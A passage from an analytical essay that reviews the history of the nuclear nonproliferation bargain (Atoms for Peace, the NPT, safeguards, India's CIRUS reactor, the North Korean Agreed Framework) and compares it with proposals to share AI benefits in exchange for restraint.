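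The pool never became an important source of fuel. Instead, after Congress loosened the law on nuclear secrets in 1954, the United States made agreements with individual countries. It signed the first with Turkey in 1955, and dozens of others followed. A typical agreement let the partner obtain a small research reactor, enriched uranium to run it, and much information that had been secret until recently. Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of the reactors, up to a limit, and Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago opened a school for foreign scientists and engineers.

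The recipient promised not to use any of this for weapons, and let American inspectors check. But the promise covered only what the United States had supplied. A government could accept a reactor and build a separate, uninspected one without breaking the agreement. Atoms for Peace therefore required much less than the Baruch Plan would have, and a state could take the benefit while keeping the option of a bomb. It could also compare offers, because from 1955 the Soviet Union was making similar ones to China and its allies in Eastern Europe.

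The agency Eisenhower had proposed was founded in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its two jobs, promoting civilian nuclear technology and policing it, conflict. Few governments wanted nuclear material from the IAEA while the United States offered such generous terms, and the agency did not open its own fuel bank until 2019.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA works today. States with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats on its board, and the wider membership elects the other 22. The IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish. If the board finds that a state is breaking its obligations, it can refer the case to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), which borrows from this model for an AI proposal,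 traces the whole system of nuclear rules and institutions back to Eisenhower's speech.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, article by article

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT together, and it came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, a state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and cannot later become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

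| Article | Who gives | What they give |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | A promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states acquire them |
| II | All other members | A promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members | Access for the IAEA to check all their peaceful nuclear material |
| III | All members | A promise to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only if the IAEA can check its use |
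| IV | All members, but mainly those with the technology | Recognition of a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the "fullest possible" exchange of equipment, materials and information |
| VI | All members, but mainly the five | Negotiations in good faith to end the arms race and disarm |
| X | All members | Freedom for any of them to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

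The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered non-nuclear states nuclear technology and the prospect of disarmament by the nuclear powers in return for giving up the bomb. A government that promises under Article II not to build a bomb also gets the same promise from its neighbours, which may be worth more to it than a reactor.

The treaty defines what non-nuclear states owe much more precisely than what they get in return. A non-nuclear state takes on a definite duty from the day it joins, and inspectors check that it complies. Article IV sets no quantity, price or date for the help it receives in return. Article VI commits members to negotiate about disarmament but sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that they must also conclude those negotiations, but it didn't say when. A non-nuclear state that thinks the five nuclear states have broken this part of the bargain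 cannot send inspectors or impose a penalty.

A promised benefit can also lose its value while the restraint remains. Article V offered non-nuclear states cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. The nuclear powers would have kept control of the devices. Enthusiasm for the idea faded, and no state ever used the provision.

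The non-nuclear states had one piece of leverage, because the NPT was originally due to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether and for how long to extend it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear states obtained a set of disarmament principles, stronger reviews every five years and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

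### Safeguards, and the plants that are hardest to check

The checks under Article III, known as safeguards, resemble a financial audit. Each state reports how much nuclear material every facility holds, receives and sends out. IAEA inspectors compare these records with their own counts and measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. The aim is to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb before anyone can turn it into one. The IAEA's working figures for "enough" are 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

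An audit of declared material can miss a programme that a government never declared. Inspectors learned this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA responded in 1997 with a voluntary protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Wasil and colleagues note that an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret work in 2002. The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty to accept safeguards, although each has opened some civilian sites to the IAEA.

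Enrichment and reprocessing pose a problem even when a state declares everything. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to 3–5% for most power stations and about 90% for weapons. The same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. Most of the work comes early, when there is the most unwanted material to remove, so uranium enriched to 4.5% has already had roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

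Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, for new fuel or for bombs. If a large plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each. Cameras and closer monitoring can reduce that uncertainty, but a state that already has separated plutonium may need only weeks to make it into a weapon, which leaves little time to react to a warning.

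The NPT forbids neither activity. Its members disagree about whether the right in Article IV extends to enrichment, but a state can build an enrichment plant, stockpile material under inspection and then give three months' notice of withdrawal. The consultants of 1946 had proposed international ownership so that inspectors would not have to judge the intentions behind lawful national plants. The NPT has that weakness, but it requires far less of states than the 1946 plan did, and nearly all of them have joined.

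In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had verified that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits at first, then gradually abandoned them. Other governments could see that an American promise might not outlast a change of president.

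### What the treaty left to other arrangements

Security guarantees came from outside the NPT, which does not promise to defend anyone. Many states that could have built a bomb relied instead on an alliance with a country that had one. The United States extended its nuclear protection to its NATO allies, Japan and South Korea. It also kept nuclear weapons in West Germany and other allied countries, arguing that this complied with Article I because the weapons stayed under American control. States without such an ally got a weaker assurance. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain declared that they would seek immediate Security Council action to help any non-nuclear member of the treaty that faced a nuclear attack. India, which had looked for firmer guarantees after China's first test in 1964, stayed out of the treaty.

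The superpowers also used pressure. In the 1970s the United States pushed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant and made Taiwan abandon similar work. Both depended on American protection, so they could not easily refuse. The Soviet Union generally required its allies to send back their used reactor fuel, which left them no plutonium to extract.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to members of the NPT. Many developing countries complained that the suppliers were taking back part of what Article IV had promised. The suppliers thought they were correcting an offer that had given away too much. The non-nuclear states had no vote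 on the change, though they were already legally bound to their side of the bargain.

### Who is in, who is out, and what happened in 2026

AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the treaty has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has not joined either.

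The figure of 191 appears to include North Korea, whose status is unclear. North Korea joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 and suspended that notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The other members have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid, partly because they do not want to show others how to leave.

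The treaty's members meet roughly every five years to review it. The conferences of 2015, 2022, and April and May 2026 all ended without an agreed document. The last to agree on one was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The 2026 conference took place in the aftermath of American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which began on 28 February. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats said that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

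The United States and Iran each accused the other of breaking the bargain. Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade and, AP reports, was keeping inspectors away from sites that the United States had bombed in June 2025. Iran complained that a nuclear-weapon state had attacked facilities that the IAEA was supposed to be safeguarding. A non-nuclear state deciding how much to reveal to inspectors could draw a worrying lesson from either complaint.

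Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes all three failures to disputes over a single region and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. This may understate the discontent over disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had removed a direct call for the two countries to begin talks on a successor. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

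## Did the nuclear offers bring states in, and did they spread the ability to build weapons?

Wasil and colleagues draw the lesson from the NPT that states will accept limits if others give them something in return. They suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications, much as the IAEA supports its members' peaceful nuclear energy. The NPT has 191 parties, but it is unclear how many joined because of such offers. Most never tried to build a bomb, so the offers may have changed little for them, and some of the technology may have helped the few that did try.

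### The states that did not want a bomb

Governments choose whether to join the treaty, and those with no interest in a bomb have the least reason to refuse. This selection problem makes it hard to tell whether the treaty slowed proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how members may differ. Some governments never wanted a bomb and joined gladly, because joining required no sacrifice and brought technical help. Others wanted one but joined under pressure from allies, and inspections then held them back. In some countries, leaders joined and their successors regretted it, but found that leaving would reveal too much. Outsiders cannot reliably tell these governments apart, since one that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

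Comparing members with outsiders can make a treaty look highly effective even when it has no effect. Suppose that 90 out of 100 states don't want nuclear weapons, and all of them join. The other ten do want them, and five of those join as well. If the treaty has no effect, all ten will still seek a bomb. About 5% of members would then be seeking one, compared with 100% of outsiders.

The order in which countries joined suggests that the problem is real. Ireland, which had campaigned for such a treaty, ratified it on the day it opened for signature in 1968, and Canada and Mexico followed within a year. West Germany and South Korea waited until 1975 and Japan until 1976. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling the bombs it had secretly built. Argentina and Brazil, which had both pursued sensitive nuclear work, joined in 1995 and 1998. But Iraq ratified in 1969 and Iran in 1970, and both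 later ran secret programmes. *Leaders and Laggards* (2004), a working paper by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar on when and why countries signed, points to both security and economic concerns. This suggests that offers of reactors had some influence but don't fully explain why countries joined.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection, the possibility that countries that joined the treaty were already less likely to seek nuclear weapons. They estimated each country's likelihood of ratifying from its measurable characteristics, then compared pairs of country-years (one country in one year) that were similar except for treaty membership. According to CSIS, the estimated probability that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a reduction of about five-sixths.

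This is probably the best estimate we have, but the pairs are matched only on things researchers can observe, which excludes a government's private wish for a bomb. Tests by Fuhrmann and Lupu indicate that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Few states have built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when secret programmes began, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's findings. Of the 13 statistical studies of the treaty that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six associated it with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

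Their estimate also covers everything that came with membership: technical help, inspections, possible punishment, and neighbours' promises not to build a bomb. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* says that inspections may have mattered by making cheating riskier, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. (North Korea separated some plutonium as a member, but first tested a bomb after announcing that it had left.) So the treaty may well have worked even if the offer of reactors did little to bring states into it.

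### What moved the reluctant ones

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty had to be both a bargain that most states found worthwhile and a cartel through which the nuclear powers kept everyone else out, although other accounts treat it as one or the other. The United States and the Soviet Union needed to coerce some states, which was feasible only because most complied without coercion. The superpowers bribed and threatened some of their own clients into signing. By acting together, they shared the burden of enforcement, and neither had to fear that the other would exploit its restraint.

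Coe and Vaynman support this with the history of the treaty's negotiation and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. If they are right, the majority of states that joined willingly mattered, even though few of them would have built a bomb, because their membership let the superpowers concentrate on a few hard cases.

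Scholars in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017) have questioned how consistently the superpowers did this. The historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. In his view, both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe once the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear forces, and Moscow was especially worried about West Germany. Non-proliferation gave way when it conflicted with more important strategic aims. The historian Hal Brands notes that the United States wanted Pakistan's cooperation despite its nuclear programme, and that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said "we will now set that aside for the time being."

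The superpowers could cooperate against new nuclear states because the NPT let both keep their own arsenals. An AI consolidation regime led by one country would ask its rival to close its programme, so it could not count on the rival's help with enforcement until that negotiation, the hardest one, was over. Cooperation has not lasted even among the nuclear powers. The Quincy Institute describes a new arms race between the United States, Russia and China that gives other states more reason to seek weapons and weakens the means of stopping them.

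West Germany is the best-documented case of an ally that wanted a bomb and gave up the idea. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) studies American policy towards it from 1954 to 1969. Gerzhoy argues that an ally in a dangerous place will want both the alliance and a bomb, because it can never be sure that its protector will stay. This differs from the usual view that an alliance prevents proliferation by making a national bomb unnecessary. On Gerzhoy's account, the protector has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally pursues a bomb, and promise to maintain it if the ally stops. The threat works if the ally depends heavily enough on that protection.

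The political scientist Nicholas Miller finds this largely convincing in *Article Review 50* (2016). He points out that West Germany had hundreds of thousands of American troops, a formal treaty guarantee and physical access to American nuclear weapons on its soil, but was still interested in having its own. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American client states explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, so protection alone often failed to remove the desire for a bomb.

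Miller also thinks Gerzhoy leaves unclear how much reassurance is enough. Troops and consultation did not fully satisfy West Germany. After the Johnson administration dropped the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet under shared control, West Germany began to consider its own weapons again. It seems to have valued a share in control in addition to protection by someone else.

*Atomic assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) compares West Germany, Japan and South Korea in detail and adds five shorter cases. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka’s Atomic Assurance*, the book finds that American coercion mattered less than scholars assume, and that an ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States did more to halt or reverse its weapons programme. This gives civil technology a role, though not quite the one Eisenhower advertised.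 Once a country's power stations need foreign fuel, the supplier can withhold it, even if a reactor might not persuade the government to give up the bomb.

The offer of civil nuclear technology was sometimes enough to bring a state into the treaty. Egypt signed in 1968 but ratified only in 1981, when it wanted to buy foreign power reactors. North Korea joined in 1985 after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying reactors, but it kept its interest in a bomb. The Soviet reactors never arrived, and North Korea did not let inspectors in under a full safeguards agreement until 1992.

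### Civil help and weapons programmes

Even if the benefits were a weak inducement, they gave recipients knowledge they could use to make weapons. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Spreading Temptation*, using data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced security threats. The relationship held even for help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors.

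Civil nuclear help makes it easier for a state to build weapons later. Trained staff learn to handle radioactive material, and a reactor produces plutonium whether or not anyone plans to extract it. A government with no interest in weapons may ignore all this for years. If a neighbour then becomes dangerous, the government can expect to build a bomb more quickly and cheaply than it could have without the help. In the participation condition, the benefit a state receives for joining gradually raises M, the value of the programme it has given up.

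Suppliers have not always been careful about where this help went. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that countries used nuclear cooperation to strengthen their alliances and other political relationships, with very little evidence that non-proliferation guided them. He extends the argument in his book *Atomic Assistance* (2012). There was a similar problem with the IAEA's own aid, which NPT members receive as their side of the bargain. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that IAEA aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle was associated with a higher likelihood of weapons programmes.

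In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig studied a narrower set of transfers, which he called sensitive assistance and defined as help with weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or plants for enrichment or reprocessing. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Examples include France's help with Israel's reprocessing plant and China's help to Pakistan. If most of the danger lies in such transfers, suppliers can offer many other kinds of nuclear help with less risk of spreading weapons.

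Fuhrmann's wider claim provoked a debate in the journal that published it, including the responses in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, so some of the correlation could reflect the recipient's intentions rather than an effect of the assistance. This is the selection problem again, but here it would make civil help look more dangerous than it is.

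The main counterargument comes from Miller (2017), *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, which finds that states with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that these programmes make a country more technically capable of building a bomb. But he argues that they also attract monitoring that can expose a secret weapons programme, and give the country more to lose from sanctions, because cutting off fuel or parts could cripple its power stations.

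His analysis covers 1954 to 2000. The news summary *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017) reports that more than 15 countries have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor came online. Only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began pursuing them after starting an energy programme, and of these only India and Pakistan have built a bomb.

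Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, including those for training and small research reactors, while Miller looked at national programmes to generate electricity. A research reactor can produce plutonium for a bomb but supplies no electricity, so its owner has less to lose if suppliers retaliate. A country with a fleet of nuclear power stations depends on its suppliers much more. Civil help could be most dangerous early, when the recipient has learned a lot but does not yet need its suppliers.

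The restraining effect also depends on who the suppliers are. According to a Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's article, the decline of the American nuclear industry leaves the United States less able to use civil trade to discourage proliferation. A country has less reason to accept American conditions if it can buy a similar reactor from a supplier that imposes fewer.

### India and the CIRUS reactor

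In 1955 Canada offered India a research reactor as part of an aid programme for Asia. Canada wanted a market for its new nuclear industry and good relations with India, which had become independent eight years earlier. The reactor, built near Bombay, resembled one at Canada's Chalk River laboratory. It used natural uranium, so India did not need enriched fuel. The United States supplied heavy water, which slows neutrons enough to keep the reaction going. India called the reactor CIRUS, from the initials of Canada, India, reactor and United States, and it began operating in 1960.

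India promised Canada and the United States that it would use the CIRUS reactor and its heavy water for peaceful purposes. Neither agreement defined "peaceful" precisely or provided for international inspections, and the IAEA did not exist when India signed them. The reactor could produce roughly enough plutonium for a bomb each year, and its design was well suited to making plutonium that would work in one.

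India then needed to extract the plutonium from the used fuel. In the early 1960s it built a reprocessing plant next to the reactor, using methods that the United States had declassified for Atoms for Peace. Indian officials had a civil reason for building the plant, as they planned to fuel a later generation of power reactors with plutonium. It began operating in the mid-1960s.

By then India had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb. While India looked for security guarantees, its scientists began studying nuclear explosions. Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi in 1971 that Canada would reconsider its cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied material in any nuclear explosive. Gandhi replied that there was no need to discuss a hypothetical case.

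On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and claimed to have kept its promise to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The NPT had promised non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful explosions, so India could say it was doing for itself what the nuclear powers had offered to do for others. Canada suspended its nuclear assistance to India within days and ended it permanently in 1976.

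CIRUS is the clearest example of what Fuhrmann describes. India wanted a bomb mostly because of China and domestic politics, not because of the aid, but the aid gave it a source of plutonium. The aid also gave India skills that Canada could not take back. India later built Dhruva, a larger reactor of the same general kind, which also produced plutonium for weapons.

Because India stayed outside the NPT, it could not get most foreign nuclear technology for three decades. Then the United States decided it wanted India as a strategic partner. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against civil nuclear exports to states that do not accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities. India separated its civil plants from its military ones, put the civil ones under safeguards and kept its bombs. A government that had joined the NPT and given up weapons to get the same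 technology could reasonably wonder whether it had made a mistake.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

CIRUS came with a promise but no serious means of checking it. The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994, was a more careful attempt to trade civil technology for restraint. IAEA inspectors had found in 1992 that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inconsistent. In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and the two governments began to negotiate.

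North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and its reprocessing plant, and to stop building two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze, and the fuel rods would stay in storage until they could leave the country. In return, the United States agreed to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. Light-water reactors are less convenient for making weapons material and need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import. Until the first was finished, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The two countries would also move towards normal relations, and the United States would give formal assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

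| Stage | What North Korea would do | What it would receive |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Freeze its reactor, reprocessing plant and construction sites | Fuel oil and preparations for the new reactors |
| When much of the first new reactor was complete, but before its key nuclear parts arrived | Satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium work | The key nuclear parts |
| When the second new reactor was complete | Finish dismantling the old facilities | Both new reactors in full |

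This sequence avoided the main weakness of the Baruch Plan, in which Moscow would have had to reveal its uranium before Washington gave up much. Neither side had to trust the other with everything at once. But it postponed the hardest steps for years, during which either government could change its mind or be replaced.

A consortium of the United States, South Korea and Japan managed the project, and South Korea agreed to pay most of the cost of the reactors. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them saw the deal as a reward for blackmail. Oil deliveries often came late, and the United States eased sanctions slowly. It did not give the full nuclear assurance or establish normal relations. Builders did not pour the concrete for the first reactor until August 2002, a few months before the target year.

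North Korea kept the freeze at Yongbyon but looked for another route to a bomb. In the late 1990s it obtained centrifuge technology for enriching uranium from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American officials confronted it in October 2002 and said it had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea then denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea had expelled the inspectors by the end of the year, and then left the NPT and extracted the plutonium from the stored rods. It tested a bomb in 2006, the year the consortium cancelled the reactors.

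Like the Baruch Plan's failure, this one has two plausible explanations. If North Korea always meant to have a bomb, the centrifuges were part of a plan to collect the benefits while cheating. If it was undecided, late oil shipments and undelivered reactors gave it reason to think that Washington would not keep its promises, and the centrifuges were a hedge. The available evidence does not show which is right, and both may be true of different people in Pyongyang or of the same people at different times. The freeze still stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years and halted work on two larger reactors that could together have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

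Bell (2023) attributes much of the success of American non-proliferation policy to the country's material power, including in civil nuclear energy, and to a domestic consensus that made its deals credible over the long term. The Agreed Framework with North Korea had the material power behind it but lacked the domestic consensus. South Korea and Japan could supply money, but they could not stop a new Congress or president from losing interest.

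### Offers to willing and to determined states

Security promises have proved no easier to keep than technical ones. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, although Moscow controlled the codes for using them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and join the NPT. In return, it received reactor fuel and American aid, and the United States, Britain and Russia assured it that they would respect its borders and not use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain had not promised to fight for Ukraine. The offer persuaded Ukraine to disarm, but a government that receives a similar one today has good reason to set q low.

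Even an offer of uncertain value can persuade a state with little interest in weapons to join, because it gives up little and gains the same restraint from its neighbours. Its membership may still be useful, because its interests can change, and inspections and the embarrassment of leaving may then deter it from seeking weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate gives some support for this. Suppliers risk helping such a state become able to build weapons, but the evidence for that risk is strongest for help with enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, which they can leave out of the offer.

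None of these cases shows civil technology alone persuading a determined government to give up the bomb for good. West Germany gave way to a protector it could not easily replace. India had no such protector, and North Korea did not depend on the United States for its defence. The most that either conceded in return for civil benefits was North Korea's eight-year freeze at Yongbyon, which it accepted only after the United States had threatened sanctions and considered air strikes.

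## What could an AI version of the nuclear bargain offer?

Several people have proposed AI versions of the nuclear bargain. They differ mainly on how much recipients should give up and whether a rival such as China would accept.

### Bargains led by the United States and its allies

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead an agreement with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards. Those that stand to gain most from AI would share the gains, especially with developing countries. Members would also work together to keep dangerous systems away from non-members, partly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. The shared benefits would compensate members for the costs of regulation, while the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them.

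Recipients could choose among cheaper access to frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, support for building local expertise, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the offer from the start. Many people in developing countries feel that the IAEA's aid fell short of its promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions. The other members could expel a country that broke the rules, which would cut it off from frontier chips and models.

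This scheme would require less of its members than a consolidation regime would, because they could still host frontier projects if they regulated them to the common standard. O'Keefe expects it to work best while private companies do most frontier development, since governments may find it harder to restrain their own projects. He leaves open whether autocracies could join.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a more confrontational plan in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies, which he calls an entente, would secure the chip supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and use its lead in AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace. Adversaries would get nothing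 at first, but he hopes they would eventually be so isolated that they would do better to stop competing and accept the same deal.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asks for restraint more directly in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The United States and its closest allies would build superintelligence together. They would offer a wider group of countries, including non-democracies, a share in its peaceful benefits and a promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would not pursue superintelligence themselves and would accept safety rules and limits on applications with military uses. Aschenbrenner would make the offer to China only once the United States was clearly going to win.

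Both Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect a rival to accept because it has lost the race or is about to. In the participation condition, the rival's weak position lowers M, since a programme that is bound to lose is worth less to its owner. But a lead large enough to decide the race probably also lowers q. A rival that foresees such an offer has reason to race harder before the offer is made, or to sabotage the leader.

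### Permission to buy chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a Secure Chips Agreement whose main reward would be access to hardware. The countries that control the supply of the most advanced AI chips would export them in large quantities only to states that regulate frontier AI and pass checks by a new International AI Agency. Belfield models this on the export rule in Article III of the NPT. A state that failed the checks would lose access until it complied again.

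Belfield thinks chips suit this purpose because very few companies can make them and buyers must keep buying new ones. New chips overtake old ones within years or even months, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. Belfield and his co-authors also estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of this kind, so the agreement would not affect most electronics.

Large importers without effective rules for frontier AI would lose out, and Belfield thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent this. He also thinks the agency would probably start without China, but argues that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the American export controls of the time did not. He accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and push excluded countries to make their own chips or find algorithms that need fewer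 of them, though the existing controls already did so.

In this scheme, members reward a country for joining by removing a barrier that they maintain. A country that already faces strict export controls could gain a lot from joining, but one that can buy as many chips as it likes would gain nothing and would join only to avoid losing that access.

### Offers that start from the needs of poorer countries

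*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) responds to the concern that AI's current course may exclude billions of people from its benefits. It combines redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also outlines what developing countries would need in place first. The framework treats safety as a condition for sharing, whereas Aschenbrenner would share benefits in exchange for restraint.

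This difference affects which states would get the most. A leader that offers benefits in return for restraint will offer the most to states that could cause it trouble, and a poor country with no prospect of a frontier programme has little to offer in return. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that neglecting a more global approach could exclude the "Global Majority", roughly the developing world, from AI's benefits in the short term and from its governance in the long term. It calls for ways of sharing that do not rely too heavily on the United States or China. This may be fairer, but the United States and China have most of what other states want.

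### What a state could receive

Clare and colleagues sort the possible benefits by the stage of the AI industry they come from. The benefits could be resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, or a share of the money these systems earn.

Development resources include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool computing power, much as European countries pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, and give researchers from poorer countries time on it. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned an innovation lab in Nairobi to build skills, as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. But each resource is of limited use without the others, and trained people can leave. Clare and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

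Access to finished systems is easier to provide because companies already want customers. The Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI, a tiny sum by the industry's standards. Companies could also charge less in poorer countries. In early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. But customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price, and lower prices alone would not help the third or so of the world's people who lack reliable internet access.

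Money is the most flexible benefit, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on anything else. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. They would make the promise before they knew whether they would ever reach the threshold, when promising costs them little, but they will most want to escape it when it falls due. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a non-profit, but Clare and colleagues note reports that it planned to abandon this structure to attract investment. Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, but only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

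All three routes are based on the AI industry, so they leave out military protection and a share in decisions, both of which West Germany wanted during the Cold War. If we instead sort benefits by what a recipient might want, there are four main groups.

| What the state wants | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money and resources | Aid that rises with the profits of AI companies, or investment in an electricity grid | A later government can stop paying |
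| Frontier AI | A model one to three generations behind the leader's best | The leader can cut off a hosted model at any time, but can never take back model weights |
| Security | Defences against cyberattacks, missiles or engineered diseases, or a promise of military protection | The recipient may depend on a protector that loses interest |
| A seat at the table | The right to add tests to those that the leader runs on its new models | The leader can ignore advice, and a binding vote would give away real power |

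Money is the easiest thing for the leader to give, and it may satisfy a state that never planned a frontier programme. A state that worries about what the leader will do with its AI has more use for security or a say in decisions. For example, the leader could promise not to build systems with certain offensive capabilities, though outsiders would need a way to check that it was keeping the promise.

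### Five problems with sharing benefits

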